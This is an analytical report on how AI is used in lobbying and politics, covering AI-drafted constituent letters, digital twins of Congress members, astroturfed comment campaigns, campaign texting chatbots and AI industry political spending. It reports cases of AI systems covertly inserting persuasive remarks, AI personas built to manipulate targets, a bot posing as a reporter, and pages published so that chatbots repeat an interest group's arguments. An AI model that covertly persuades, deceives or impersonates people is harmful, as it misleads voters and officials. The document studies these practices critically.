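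Some voters now ask chatbots for voting advice as well as information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places in an open primary for mayor. She asked Claude for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had told Claude to favour Bass. If someone had, the voter would have received the message while she was deciding how to vote, without a campaign paying to reach her. The eight-week experiment did not test this situation, because its chatbot could only add a sentence or two to conversations about other subjects.

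## Can lawmakers and officials be persuaded or modelled in the same way?

Unlike the members of the public in most persuasion experiments, a lawmaker has advisers, hears from rival lobbyists, and must consider what party leaders want and whether voters might punish the wrong choice. The lawmaker has probably met the lobbyist before and expects to again, so a lobbyist who misleads the office once may not get another meeting. A conversation that moves an ordinary British adult by 10 points might therefore move a member of parliament much less.

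### What lobbyists offer

Political scientists disagree about what lobbying mainly consists of. In exchange theories, an interest group trades donations or electoral support for votes on bills, or at least for access. In information theories, the group knows things the lawmaker doesn't, such as how many jobs a rule would eliminate or how angry voters are about it. The lawmaker has to decide how far to believe a source with an obvious interest in the answer.

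Lobbyists spend much of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them, which is puzzling if their aim is to buy votes or change minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue instead that lobbyists are helping these allies to do more. A lawmaker cares about many issues but has little time and few staff, so a lobbyist's research, political intelligence and drafting act like a matching grant that the lawmaker can use only for the lobbyist's cause.

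Suppose a senator's office can spend 40 hours a month on school meals and each amendment takes 20 hours to prepare, so it can produce two a month. If an anti-hunger charity does 12 hours of the work on each amendment, the office needs only 8 hours for each and can produce five, even though the senator's opinion of school meals hasn't changed.

The kind of AI persuasion measured in the experiments matters most if the information theories of lobbying are right. A chatbot can supply facts quickly, although a lawmaker's staff can check them quickly too. AI helps less if lobbying is an exchange, because somebody still has to provide the money or the votes. If Hall and Deardorff are right, AI could change lobbying a great deal without persuading anyone, by making research and drafting cheaper.

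Information about voters is a special case because lawmakers have strong reasons to want it. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* reports that those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. This responsiveness is encouraging for democracy, but it also gives interest groups a reason to fake local opinion.

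### AI-written letters to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether AI could write convincing constituent letters, and describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on these letters and had it write new ones. In 2020 they sent about 7,200 state legislators four or five emails each, 32,398 in total, some written by students and some by GPT-3.

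Legislators replied to the AI-written emails about 2 percentage points less often than to the human-written ones. This small difference was probably real, because with roughly 16,000 emails of each kind, chance would rarely produce a gap of much more than 1 point. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, the GPT-3 emails had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. On the other three issues, their reply rate was about 4 points lower.

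Some of GPT-3's mistakes were easy to spot. One email signed "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be from a single father, and at least one legislator noticed. Other emails shifted from one side of the gun debate to the other. The experiment took place two years before ChatGPT was released, and current models would make far fewer such errors, so the 2-point gap is now mainly of historical interest.

A reply suggests that the legislator's office took the sender for a real constituent or replies to nearly everyone. It doesn't show that the legislator read the email, let alone changed position. Kreps and Kriner did not measure opinions or votes, and the large persuasion experiments recruited members of the public, so neither can show how far an AI system would shift a lawmaker's or civil servant's view of a bill.

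The experiment is more informative about astroturfing. A letter has traditionally been a useful signal to politicians because it takes effort to write, and Kreps and Kriner expect that signal to weaken as the effort disappears. They suggest that politicians may have to rely more on district polls and town meetings. That would protect them from fake letters, but letters that real constituents took the time to write would also count for less. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out to study such effects, including what happens when people know that AI may have drafted a message.

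### A digital twin of Congress

Lawmakers are in one respect easier to model than most people, because they publish so much. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a daily updated database of more than 3 million posts on X, formerly Twitter, by 1,171 current and former members of Congress. To create each member's digital twin, they gave a small, free version of Meta's Llama 3 the member's name and, for each task, the member's most relevant earlier post.

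The researchers first tested whether the twins could imitate 100 members. Each twin completed 100 posts from their opening words, and a simple program tried to tell the results from real posts. The program was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 55% when it tried to separate two batches of the same member's real posts. For 16 of the 100 members, the twin's posts were as hard to tell from the real ones as the real ones were from each other. Helm and colleagues describe the imitations as "largely indistinguishable", which overstates these results.

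They then used the twins to predict votes:

1. ChatGPT wrote 20 questions about a bill, such as whether it gave enough support to public health.
2. Each twin answered every question 20 times in the form of a post.
3. The researchers converted the answers into numbers and placed members with similar answers close together on a map.
4. To predict one member's vote, a program looked at how that member's nearest neighbours on the map had really voted.

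Because of the last step, the method can't forecast a House vote before it happens. In the test, the program used the votes of nine-tenths of the members on the bill to predict how the rest voted.

Across 13 House bills, the twins' median accuracy was 87%, compared with 88% for a rule that each member votes with the majority of their party. The twins' figure is slightly inflated, as Helm and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the best of five settings for each bill after seeing how each one did. The simplest explanation for these results is that the twins' answers mostly reveal which party a member belongs to. That is still more than the earlier posts reveal, since a map based only on those posts was 62% accurate, no better than assuming that everyone votes with the majority of the House.

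A lobbyist already knows everyone's party and is more interested in the members who might break with it. Helm and colleagues argue that their method predicts votes better than party affiliation does when party affiliation is a poor predictor. They also used House votes to predict how senators would vote on the same bill, which is closer to something a lobbyist could use. However, only four of the bills had a recorded Senate vote.

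| Bill | Digital twins | Party line |
|---|---|---|
| American Rescue Plan (Covid relief) | 94% | 100% |
| CHIPS and Science Act (semiconductors) | 73% | 82% |
| Renewal of foreign surveillance powers | 74% | 69% |
| Debt ceiling agreement | 70% | 65% |

The twins did better on the last two bills by 5 percentage points, or about five senators, which could matter in a close vote. But they did worse by more than 5 points on the other two, and averaged 78% across the four, compared with 79%. A lobbyist would need to know in advance which kind of bill was coming. The lobbyist may also have little time to act on the forecast, since the Senate voted on the debt ceiling one day after the House.

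#### Who might switch?

To find possible rebels, Helm and colleagues gave each senator a "flip score":

flip score = 1 ÷ distance to the nearest House member of the same party who broke ranks.

A Republican senator whose twin answers much like the twin of a rebel Republican in the House gets a high score. If nobody in the party broke ranks, the score is zero. The researchers then sorted the non-zero scores for each bill into fifths, labelled 0.2 to 1.0, and compared them with what senators did. The best-fitting line was

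share who crossed party lines = 0.10 + 0.22 × score,

which gives about 14% for the lowest fifth and 32% for the highest. The line fits well (R² = 0.84), but it fits six group averages from four bills, and about two-thirds of the senators with the highest scores still voted with their party.

Helm and colleagues suggest that activists and lobbyists spend more effort on senators with high scores. This equates being likely to switch with being open to a lobbyist's persuasion. If a solar energy association phoned the ten highest-scoring senators and three crossed party lines, all three might have done so without the call. In that case, the association would have done better to phone senators with middling scores. Testing whether the calls made a difference would take an experiment in which lobbyists contacted a randomly chosen group of high-scoring senators and left the others alone.

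Posts on X are also a limited source, and Helm and colleagues say a proper twin would need speeches, emails to constituents and voting records too. They cite another system, Political Actor Agent, which used voting records and constituency details to predict 92.1% of House votes between 2021 and 2024. That figure can't be compared directly with the 88% for the party rule, because the two cover different sets of votes.

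### Profiles in the GoLaxy documents

Foreign governments also have reasons to study American lawmakers. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, found 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, in April 2025. He and his colleague Brett Benson later published the documents. According to Benson and Goldstein's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), GoLaxy's method is to collect social media data to profile people, then use AI personas that adapt to each target to engage and manipulate them.

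According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), GoLaxy claims in one document to have virtual profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. All those listed were Republicans, though the newspaper thinks the company probably also collected information on Democrats. The documents also mention more than 2,000 other American political and public figures. The documents don't show how detailed the information on politicians is or what GoLaxy does with it. A profile could be a psychological study or just a short list of someone's positions on Taiwan and trade, of the kind any embassy might keep.

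GoLaxy denies building psychological profiles and says it has not specially collected data on American officials. After The New York Times asked for comment, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website, which makes the denial less convincing. But the claims in the documents may also be exaggerated, because a company selling propaganda tools to a government has good reason to overstate what they can do. Former American officials had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running an influence operation in the United States. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's policy, apparently with little effect, and public opposition eventually forced the government to change course.

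*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes GoLaxy as one of many Chinese firms that monitor and steer public opinion, mostly for domestic government bodies that fear online criticism. Researchers who examined the fake accounts named in GoLaxy's files found that they were at an early stage of development. Fully automatic systems still seemed to be mainly in testing, and most of the industry's products depended on human operators. Ohlberg expects generative AI to help especially with work abroad, since these firms are short of people who write foreign languages well.

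In July 2026 Kat Cammack, a Republican representative from Florida, made the much stronger claim at a conference that the Chinese government had deployed digital twins of every member of Congress. Garely points out in *Has China cloned your congressman?* that she offered no evidence, and the GoLaxy documents don't supply it either. Even if all 117 people profiled in them were still in office, they would make up only 22% of the 535 members, and a profile is a digital twin only if it can predict what the person will do.

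Garely argues that China could easily build such twins, whether or not it has. That seems right, since Helm and colleagues built theirs from public posts and a free model. He adds that a twin needs to give its owner only a slight advantage, for example by letting a diplomat rehearse a negotiation and test whether flattery or pressure works better. But the one published test for Congress found no overall advantage over knowing a politician's party. Garely also concedes that a model trained on public statements learns the image that politicians and their advisers choose to present. It might predict next week's press release well but be wrong about what the politician would accept in private.

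### Officials who consult chatbots

Lawmakers and officials also ask AI for information. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. About six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common use was background research on policy (42%), followed by writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%).

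With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 27% would be about 2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 10-point rise, though a difference in the sorts of people the two surveys reached could. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% and 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% and 23%). "Informs" covers everything from checking a date to adopting an argument, and the true influence could be larger or smaller than respondents report.

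*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff to describe how they use AI. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama asked ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives, and compared it to talking to an expert who may not always be right. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write questions for them.

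Unlike the voters who heard covert remarks about basic income, Flood had chosen the topic, wanted an answer and was working on a bill that later passed. The choice of witnesses may matter even more, because it affects what every member of the subcommittee hears. If the chatbot suggests three economists and no tenants, a renters' group may never get to make its case. Biased or mistaken answers could enter the process at these points, though none of this shows that AI has changed a vote.

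The rules leave most decisions to individual offices. House guidance forbids staff to enter constituents' personal information into AI tools or to use AI to create deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. Most staff who spoke to the newspaper said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, about half of which are in use. Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians, but that doesn't prevent it from giving a one-sided summary of a housing bill. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has gone further than most, with compulsory training, a ban on AI-written final products and unannounced checks.

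Chatbots could also weaken lobbyists. Sydney Broome, a congressional press secretary, says AI saves her three or four hours a week, and an aide in another office uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, this help is a subsidy that no interest group controls. An office that can draft its own amendment needs less help from the anti-hunger charity, though the charity would still have its knowledge of school kitchens and its sense of which other senators might agree.

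Some offices are building their own rough equivalent of a digital twin. One Democratic aide described feeding a lawmaker's past statements to an AI system so that it could write in the lawmaker's voice. An office has private drafts and corrections that outsiders lack, so its model could well be better than one built from public posts, and more valuable to a lobbyist who obtained it.

### How the early forecasts have held up

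Soon after ChatGPT appeared, John Nay of Stanford University tested whether a language model could do part of a lobbyist's job (*Large Language Models as Lobbyists*). The model read a summary of a bill and a company's description of its business, and decided whether the bill was relevant to the company. If so, it wrote a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. GPT-3.5 judged relevance correctly in 75.1% of 485 cases, only slightly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering "not relevant". The previous version had scored 52.2%, however, and Nay reasonably expected rapid improvement.

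The model seems to have been overconfident, although Nay considered its confidence fairly well calibrated. It was more than 90% confident in 433 of the 485 cases but right in only 79% of those.

The sample letter shows a more serious problem. GPT-3.5 wrote it on behalf of Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill that would make the government negotiate drug prices and allow competitors to make a drug if the negotiations failed. One would normally expect a drug company to oppose both provisions, but the letter praised them and asked vaguely for "additional incentives" to negotiate. The model had correctly identified the bill as relevant to Alkermes but apparently not which side the company should be on. A current model would be much less likely to make that mistake, but a company would still want someone to check a letter before it went out in its name.

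Nay predicted that AI would first assist human lobbyists and then gradually work with less human supervision. Something similar has happened among the people being lobbied. A member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff pasted a chatbot's answer, including the time and the words "Claude responded", into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill. Luna was unconcerned and said that most staff use AI.

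Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier predicted in *AI and Political Lobbying* (Schneier on Security, January 2023) that AI would find the members of Congress with the most leverage over a policy, identify the weakest points in the process and write messages to exploit them. They thought a lobbyist with ChatGPT lacked only precise targeting, which AI could also provide.

The evidence so far gives that part of the forecast little support. The closest thing to such targeting in the published research is the flip score, which predicts only modestly well which members will rebel and does not show which members could be persuaded. Sanders and Schneier also imagined AI concentrating on undecided members, as they say human lobbyists do. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists mostly help their allies, finding the undecided would be less useful than it sounds.

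They were right that AI use would be hard to detect. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails almost as often as the students', and Luna's aide attracted attention only by copying too much. They also still seem right that lobbying would continue to need insiders with access to the legislature and people to supply donations. Nay agreed that donations arguably matter more than anything a language model can write.

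Sanders and Schneier also note that lobbying firms tend to work in a single state because laws and procedures differ so much, and they expected AI to make it easier to work in many states at once. Help with drafting should also be most useful in state legislatures. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Washington Post that she uses AI for policy research, speeches, emails to constituents and writing legislation. If an insurance association offered legislators like her a finished bill, adapted to each state's law and accompanied by a speech, it would only need to find a few who already agreed and were short of time, rather than persuade anyone.

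## How have companies and interest groups used these tools so far?

Persuasion has played little part in the best-documented campaigns so far, most of which sent officials large numbers of public comments on a pending decision. Fake and mass-produced comments are older than language models and don't require them, though journalists often suspect AI. In 2023 a commission in Ohio received 1,100 comments in favour of fracking, identical except for the senders' details. They arrived in five batches, each within a single minute. According to an opinion piece in Ohio Capital Journal (2024), they came from Consumer Energy Alliance, an oil and gas public relations firm.

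### Gas heaters in California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters, to encourage a switch to electric ones. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

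A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. Sempra therefore had a motive to pay for the campaign, but this doesn't show that it did.

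CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the method in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. The company contacted more than half a million people from its database, and about 4% of them sent an email, assuming nobody sent more than one. The district then amended the rules, and Klink says a second round brought in three times as many emails as the first.

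Some of the emails look fraudulent. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. District staff asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they knew about the emails, and only five replied. Two said they had sent theirs, and three said they knew nothing about them. The five probably weren't a random sample, because someone whose name has been misused has more reason to reply. Even if they were, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

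It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger denies using it in this campaign, though he confirms that CiviClick offers clients AI to personalise messages. He had a reason to advertise AI to customers, but also a reason to play it down once campaigners were calling for a fraud investigation. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district found the emails suspicious after examining their language and metadata, but did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them. The headline on the republished investigation therefore claims more than the evidence supports.

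People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The vote was 7–5, so a small influence could have changed the outcome, though the reporting doesn't identify a member whose vote the emails changed. The decision wasn't final, since the board sent the rules back for more work on alternatives (Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*).

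A similar campaign took place around San Francisco, where the air district planned to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a software company that sent the district at least 85 letters. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten emails that used people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The company advertises that its platform, Speak4, uses AI, but that doesn't prove AI wrote these messages. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, and the Council claimed victory.

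The oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not answer Green's questions about what the money was for. Takemura dates the Speak4 emails to 2025, so the donation seems to have come after at least some of them. The money may have funded later stages of the campaign or something else.

### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, a data centre planned for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico, needs an air quality permit for its gas-powered fuel cells. In June 2026, residents of the state's three largest cities said their names had appeared on supportive comments without their permission, after canvassers for the project approached them. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, began investigating the developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico DOJ investigates alleged fake public comments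 on Project Jupiter*).

Torrez set out his findings so far in a letter on 14 October (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*). His office had analysed all 17,419 comments and found three suspicious groups.

| Comments | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One form letter supporting the project | 10,000 to 10,600 | 9,000 internet addresses, mostly one comment each |
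| Mostly opposing the permit | About 4,700 | 17 internet addresses |
| In the names of officials, local governments and organisations | 22 | One computer |

If the groups don't overlap, only about 2,100 to 2,700 comments remain, or 12% to 16% of the total.

The evidence of fraud is strongest for the smallest group, because several of the officials told Torrez that they had not written or authorised the comments. The form letters are harder to judge. The project's website offers such a letter, and many senders match its list of supporters, but most gave phone numbers from outside New Mexico. The 17 addresses sent an average of 276 comments each. A few forgers could have written these, or a campaign group's website could have forwarded its supporters' comments. Torrez stressed that he had not established who was responsible for any comment, or what they intended.

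Bowling reports no finding about AI, and sending the same letter 10,000 times doesn't require a language model. The permit was still pending in October, so the comments had not yet changed a decision. Torrez asked the state's environment department to set the suspicious comments aside and to consider reopening the comment period if it couldn't verify them.

### A solar farm in Ohio

Far fewer comments were disputed in Ohio, where Open Road Renewables wanted to build a $98 million solar farm called Crossroads in Morrow County. Its vice president, Doug Herling, found at least 34 comments, all opposing the project, from people who had apparently given false names or falsely claimed to live in the county. Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) reports that the news site looked up the names in two online directories and could match only one to the town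 given. An email to that person bounced. The directories are unlikely to have missed 33 out of 34 people, although they do miss some.

Herling then removed the apparently false, anonymous and duplicate comments and counted the rest. More than 78% favoured the solar farm, but in the three townships where the company would build it, only 44% did. The developer had an interest in this count, and some of the anonymous comments Herling removed may have come from real opponents.

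In March 2026 the Ohio Power Siting Board refused the permit. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the suspicious comments but found substantial opposition without them. The comments probably mattered less than a 2–1 vote against the project by the trustees of Cardington township, who had been neutral. The board's staff had recommended approval because local governments weren't unanimous in opposing the project, but they reversed their position after that vote.

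So the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. The reporting doesn't identify anyone who paid for them. It also doesn't mention AI, and one person could type 34 short comments in an afternoon without it.

### Licence-plate cameras in Tennessee

The use of AI is clearer in a campaign for Flock, a company whose roadside cameras record licence plates. In July 2026, as residents of Knoxville argued over the cameras, a new nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted people to ask for their support for Flock and offered to have AI draft their emails to officials. Sledge (2026) reports in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that one recipient, Ashley Smith, noticed the group would supply a draft only if she said she was in favour. She instead wrote her own angry email to her elected officials and a local blog.

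The nonprofit said it had partnered with Flock and had designed and run the campaign independently. A resident who agrees with an AI-written draft and sends it is expressing a real opinion, though critics call the campaign astroturfing. If anything was dishonest, it was presenting the campaign as neighbours organising themselves. The campaign failed when the county commission voted in August to cancel Flock's contract.

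### How a campaign can mislead officials without persuading anyone

These campaigns try to change what officials believe about the public. For genuine emails, the number an official receives is

people contacted × share who hold the view × share of those who write.

Suppose a campaign contacts 500,000 people, 20% of them oppose a rule, and 20% of those opponents write to an official. The official gets 20,000 emails. If AI makes writing so easy that 40% of the opponents do it, the official gets 40,000, although nobody has changed their mind. Persuasion would have to raise the share of people who oppose the rule, which is much harder. A campaign can also contact only people who are likely to agree with it, or invent senders without contacting anyone.

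Even 20,000 genuine emails would have come from only about 1 in 850 people in the Los Angeles air district. They would show that some residents cared enough to click, but not what most residents wanted. Officials may still take such emails seriously, since Butler and Nickerson found that legislators follow local opinion when they learn of it. Like Kreps and Kriner, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, worries that officials will learn less from comments once AI removes the effort of writing them (Planning Magazine). Genuine opponents, such as the people at the Los Angeles meeting who worried about the cost of new appliances, could also lose credibility.

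AI can also make mass emails harder to detect. Torrez's office could group more than 10,000 comments because they contained the same letter. A language model could have written 10,000 different letters, each mentioning a different street or family budget. Clevinger says CiviClick's personalised messages worked better on the air district than form letters would have, though he denies that AI wrote them.

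### Texting voters

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used AI to try to change people's minds. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to persuade them. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one even though he describes himself as "pretty against AI" and wants to let communities block data centres. He said using it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

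Convos sells campaigns a chatbot built from a candidate's biography, policies and past remarks. The chatbot sends each voter a short opening text and answers any replies. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose in the opening text that it comes from an AI agent, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Convos co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that voters can text the same number again at any time until the election, which could make the service useful to people who decide late.

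Getting people to reply is difficult. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts used Convos to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of the candidate Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded. That is about 0.9%, almost the same as the share of people who had a conversation after seeing Chen and colleagues' Meta advertisement with a $1 payment. If one in twenty of those who replied switched to Taylor, the texts gained her about 500 votes. Even that could be an overestimate, since a reply may be a single word.

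Campaigns can benefit from voters' replies to chatbots even if nobody changes their mind, because they can use what each voter wants to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Republican strategists were also using AI to simulate voters' attitudes, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), but in April an operative still described AI agents that persuade voters by phone as something for the future.

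### Changing what chatbots say

Campaigns have also begun to worry about what voters read about them in chatbot answers. Voters now ask candidates whether ChatGPT's answers about them are true, and some campaigns use Campsight, a product that monitors answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI (WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026)).

A campaign can try to change those answers without access to the model. When a chatbot searches the web before answering, its answer depends partly on the pages it finds, so new or clearer pages may change it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advises campaigns to spell out their candidates' positions on specific issues online, and to treat their websites as sources of information rather than mainly as fundraising tools. The study also found that chatbots often cited YouTube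 clips of old interviews.

Much of this is ordinary publishing, and it may help a voter who asks where a candidate stands on housing get a better answer. Interest groups might gain more from it than candidates do, because well-known politicians already have thousands of pages written about them, while an obscure ballot measure on dialysis clinics may have very few. If a clinic company wrote the clearest of those pages, a chatbot might repeat its arguments to people deciding how to vote. Whether this works is an open question. A researcher could test it by asking chatbots the same questions before and after a group published new pages, and comparing the results with those for similar measures where nobody published anything new.

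### What lobbyists say they use AI for

Several lobbyists interviewed in Canada for *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026) describe more routine uses. Muhammad Ali of the firm Crestview Strategy uses AI mostly for research, such as summarising what a politician has said about an issue over time or transcribing a news conference. Other lobbyists use the platform PoliTraQ to monitor bills, summarise government meetings and track the effect of their advocacy. Its founder, Chris Moffatt Armes, says it can find passages similar in meaning to the search terms as well as exact matches, and that such tools help small firms and nonprofits most. In the United States, *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs* (Campaigns & Elections, 2026), another sponsored article, promotes AI for writing weekly reports to clients.

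All of this is drafting and tracking. It saves time, but it doesn't predict how an official will respond or try to persuade them. Ali's summaries come closest to human modelling, because a record of everything a minister has said about housing could also be used to predict the minister's reaction to a new proposal. Ali still makes that prediction himself. He says AI may suggest an effective argument, but a lobbyist has to fit it to the personality and views of a particular politician or official.

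Rob LeForte, who runs the firm First Lake Solutions, doubts that AI could do this well, because much of what lobbyists know about politicians and their staff is learned over coffee or at receptions and never appears online. That would be less of an obstacle for a firm that gave a model its own notes from twenty years of meetings. Christian von Donat of Impact Public Affairs says some firms are "all in" on AI and are considering building their own software.

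These accounts come from a few people willing to be quoted, and lobbyists have an interest in telling clients that relationships are irreplaceable. A firm with a useful model of a minister would have little reason to tell a reporter about it.

### Why the known cases are a poor guide

Most of the comment campaigns came to light because somebody made a mistake or had a reason to look. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. In New Mexico, residents found their names on comments. The Ohio developer checked its opponents' comments while it was fighting for its permit. Klink publicly took credit for the Los Angeles campaign. A campaign that got people's consent, varied its wording and kept quiet afterwards might go undetected.

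Any estimate of the total number of campaigns depends almost entirely on how many escape notice. Six reported campaigns would mean 12 in total if reporters usually caught half of them, and 300 if they caught one in fifty. The known cases probably overrepresent clumsy campaigns, because identical letters are easy to spot, and energy disputes, because much of the reporting comes from news sites that cover climate and clean energy.

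Vendors' advertising also makes the known campaigns look too effective. CiviClick and Klink were advertising for clients when they described their victory, so they had a strong incentive to take credit for a close vote that a gas utility and dozens of local governments also tried to influence. There is no reason to expect this exaggeration to cancel out the undercount of campaigns caused by secrecy.

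## What extra influence does a company gain by building the AI itself?

A company that builds AI could gain influence in at least four ways that most of its customers can't. It decides what its models will say, including which positions they will argue for, and customers have to accept those choices. It can change a chatbot's instructions for every user at once. It has new models before anyone else does, and it may learn from what people tell its chatbots. Outsiders have seen the first two produce political changes in a chatbot's answers. The use of unreleased models or private conversations for lobbying is still conjecture.

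### Lobbying and campaign money

AI developers would have considerable influence even if no chatbot could persuade anyone. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, with Microsoft, Meta and Google leading the spending. The total is rough because it can include payments for other issues on the same filing and leaves out companies' in-house lobbying. It also includes spending by some of the industry's opponents, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

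Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, about 26% of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year before.

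The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

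The two networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side clearly got the result it wanted. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in races where their money could make a difference, cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent most of it backing losing candidates. These losses may also weaken the groups in Congress, since White attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage to lawmakers' fear of their dominance.

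### Did any of it pay for persuasive AI?

The closest known case is Acutus, a news site with no named staff that published 94 articles in under four months, some of them attacking critics of the AI industry. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran the articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's code referred to an "AI interviewer". A reporter called Michael Chen, who emailed one of the industry's critics for comment, appears to have been a bot.

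Johnston traced the site to a public relations firm that lists a Republican consultancy as a client. The consultancy's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. This evidence was only circumstantial, but according to the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future then said that a vendor appeared to have used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor.

OpenAI's own role is harder to establish. The company says it hasn't funded Leading the Future or its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, and that Brockman donates in a personal capacity. But Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" in how Leading the Future operates, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that its two leaders make all the decisions.

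Acutus probably persuaded few people directly, since Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. But its operators invited AI crawlers to read its articles, perhaps hoping that chatbots would repeat them.

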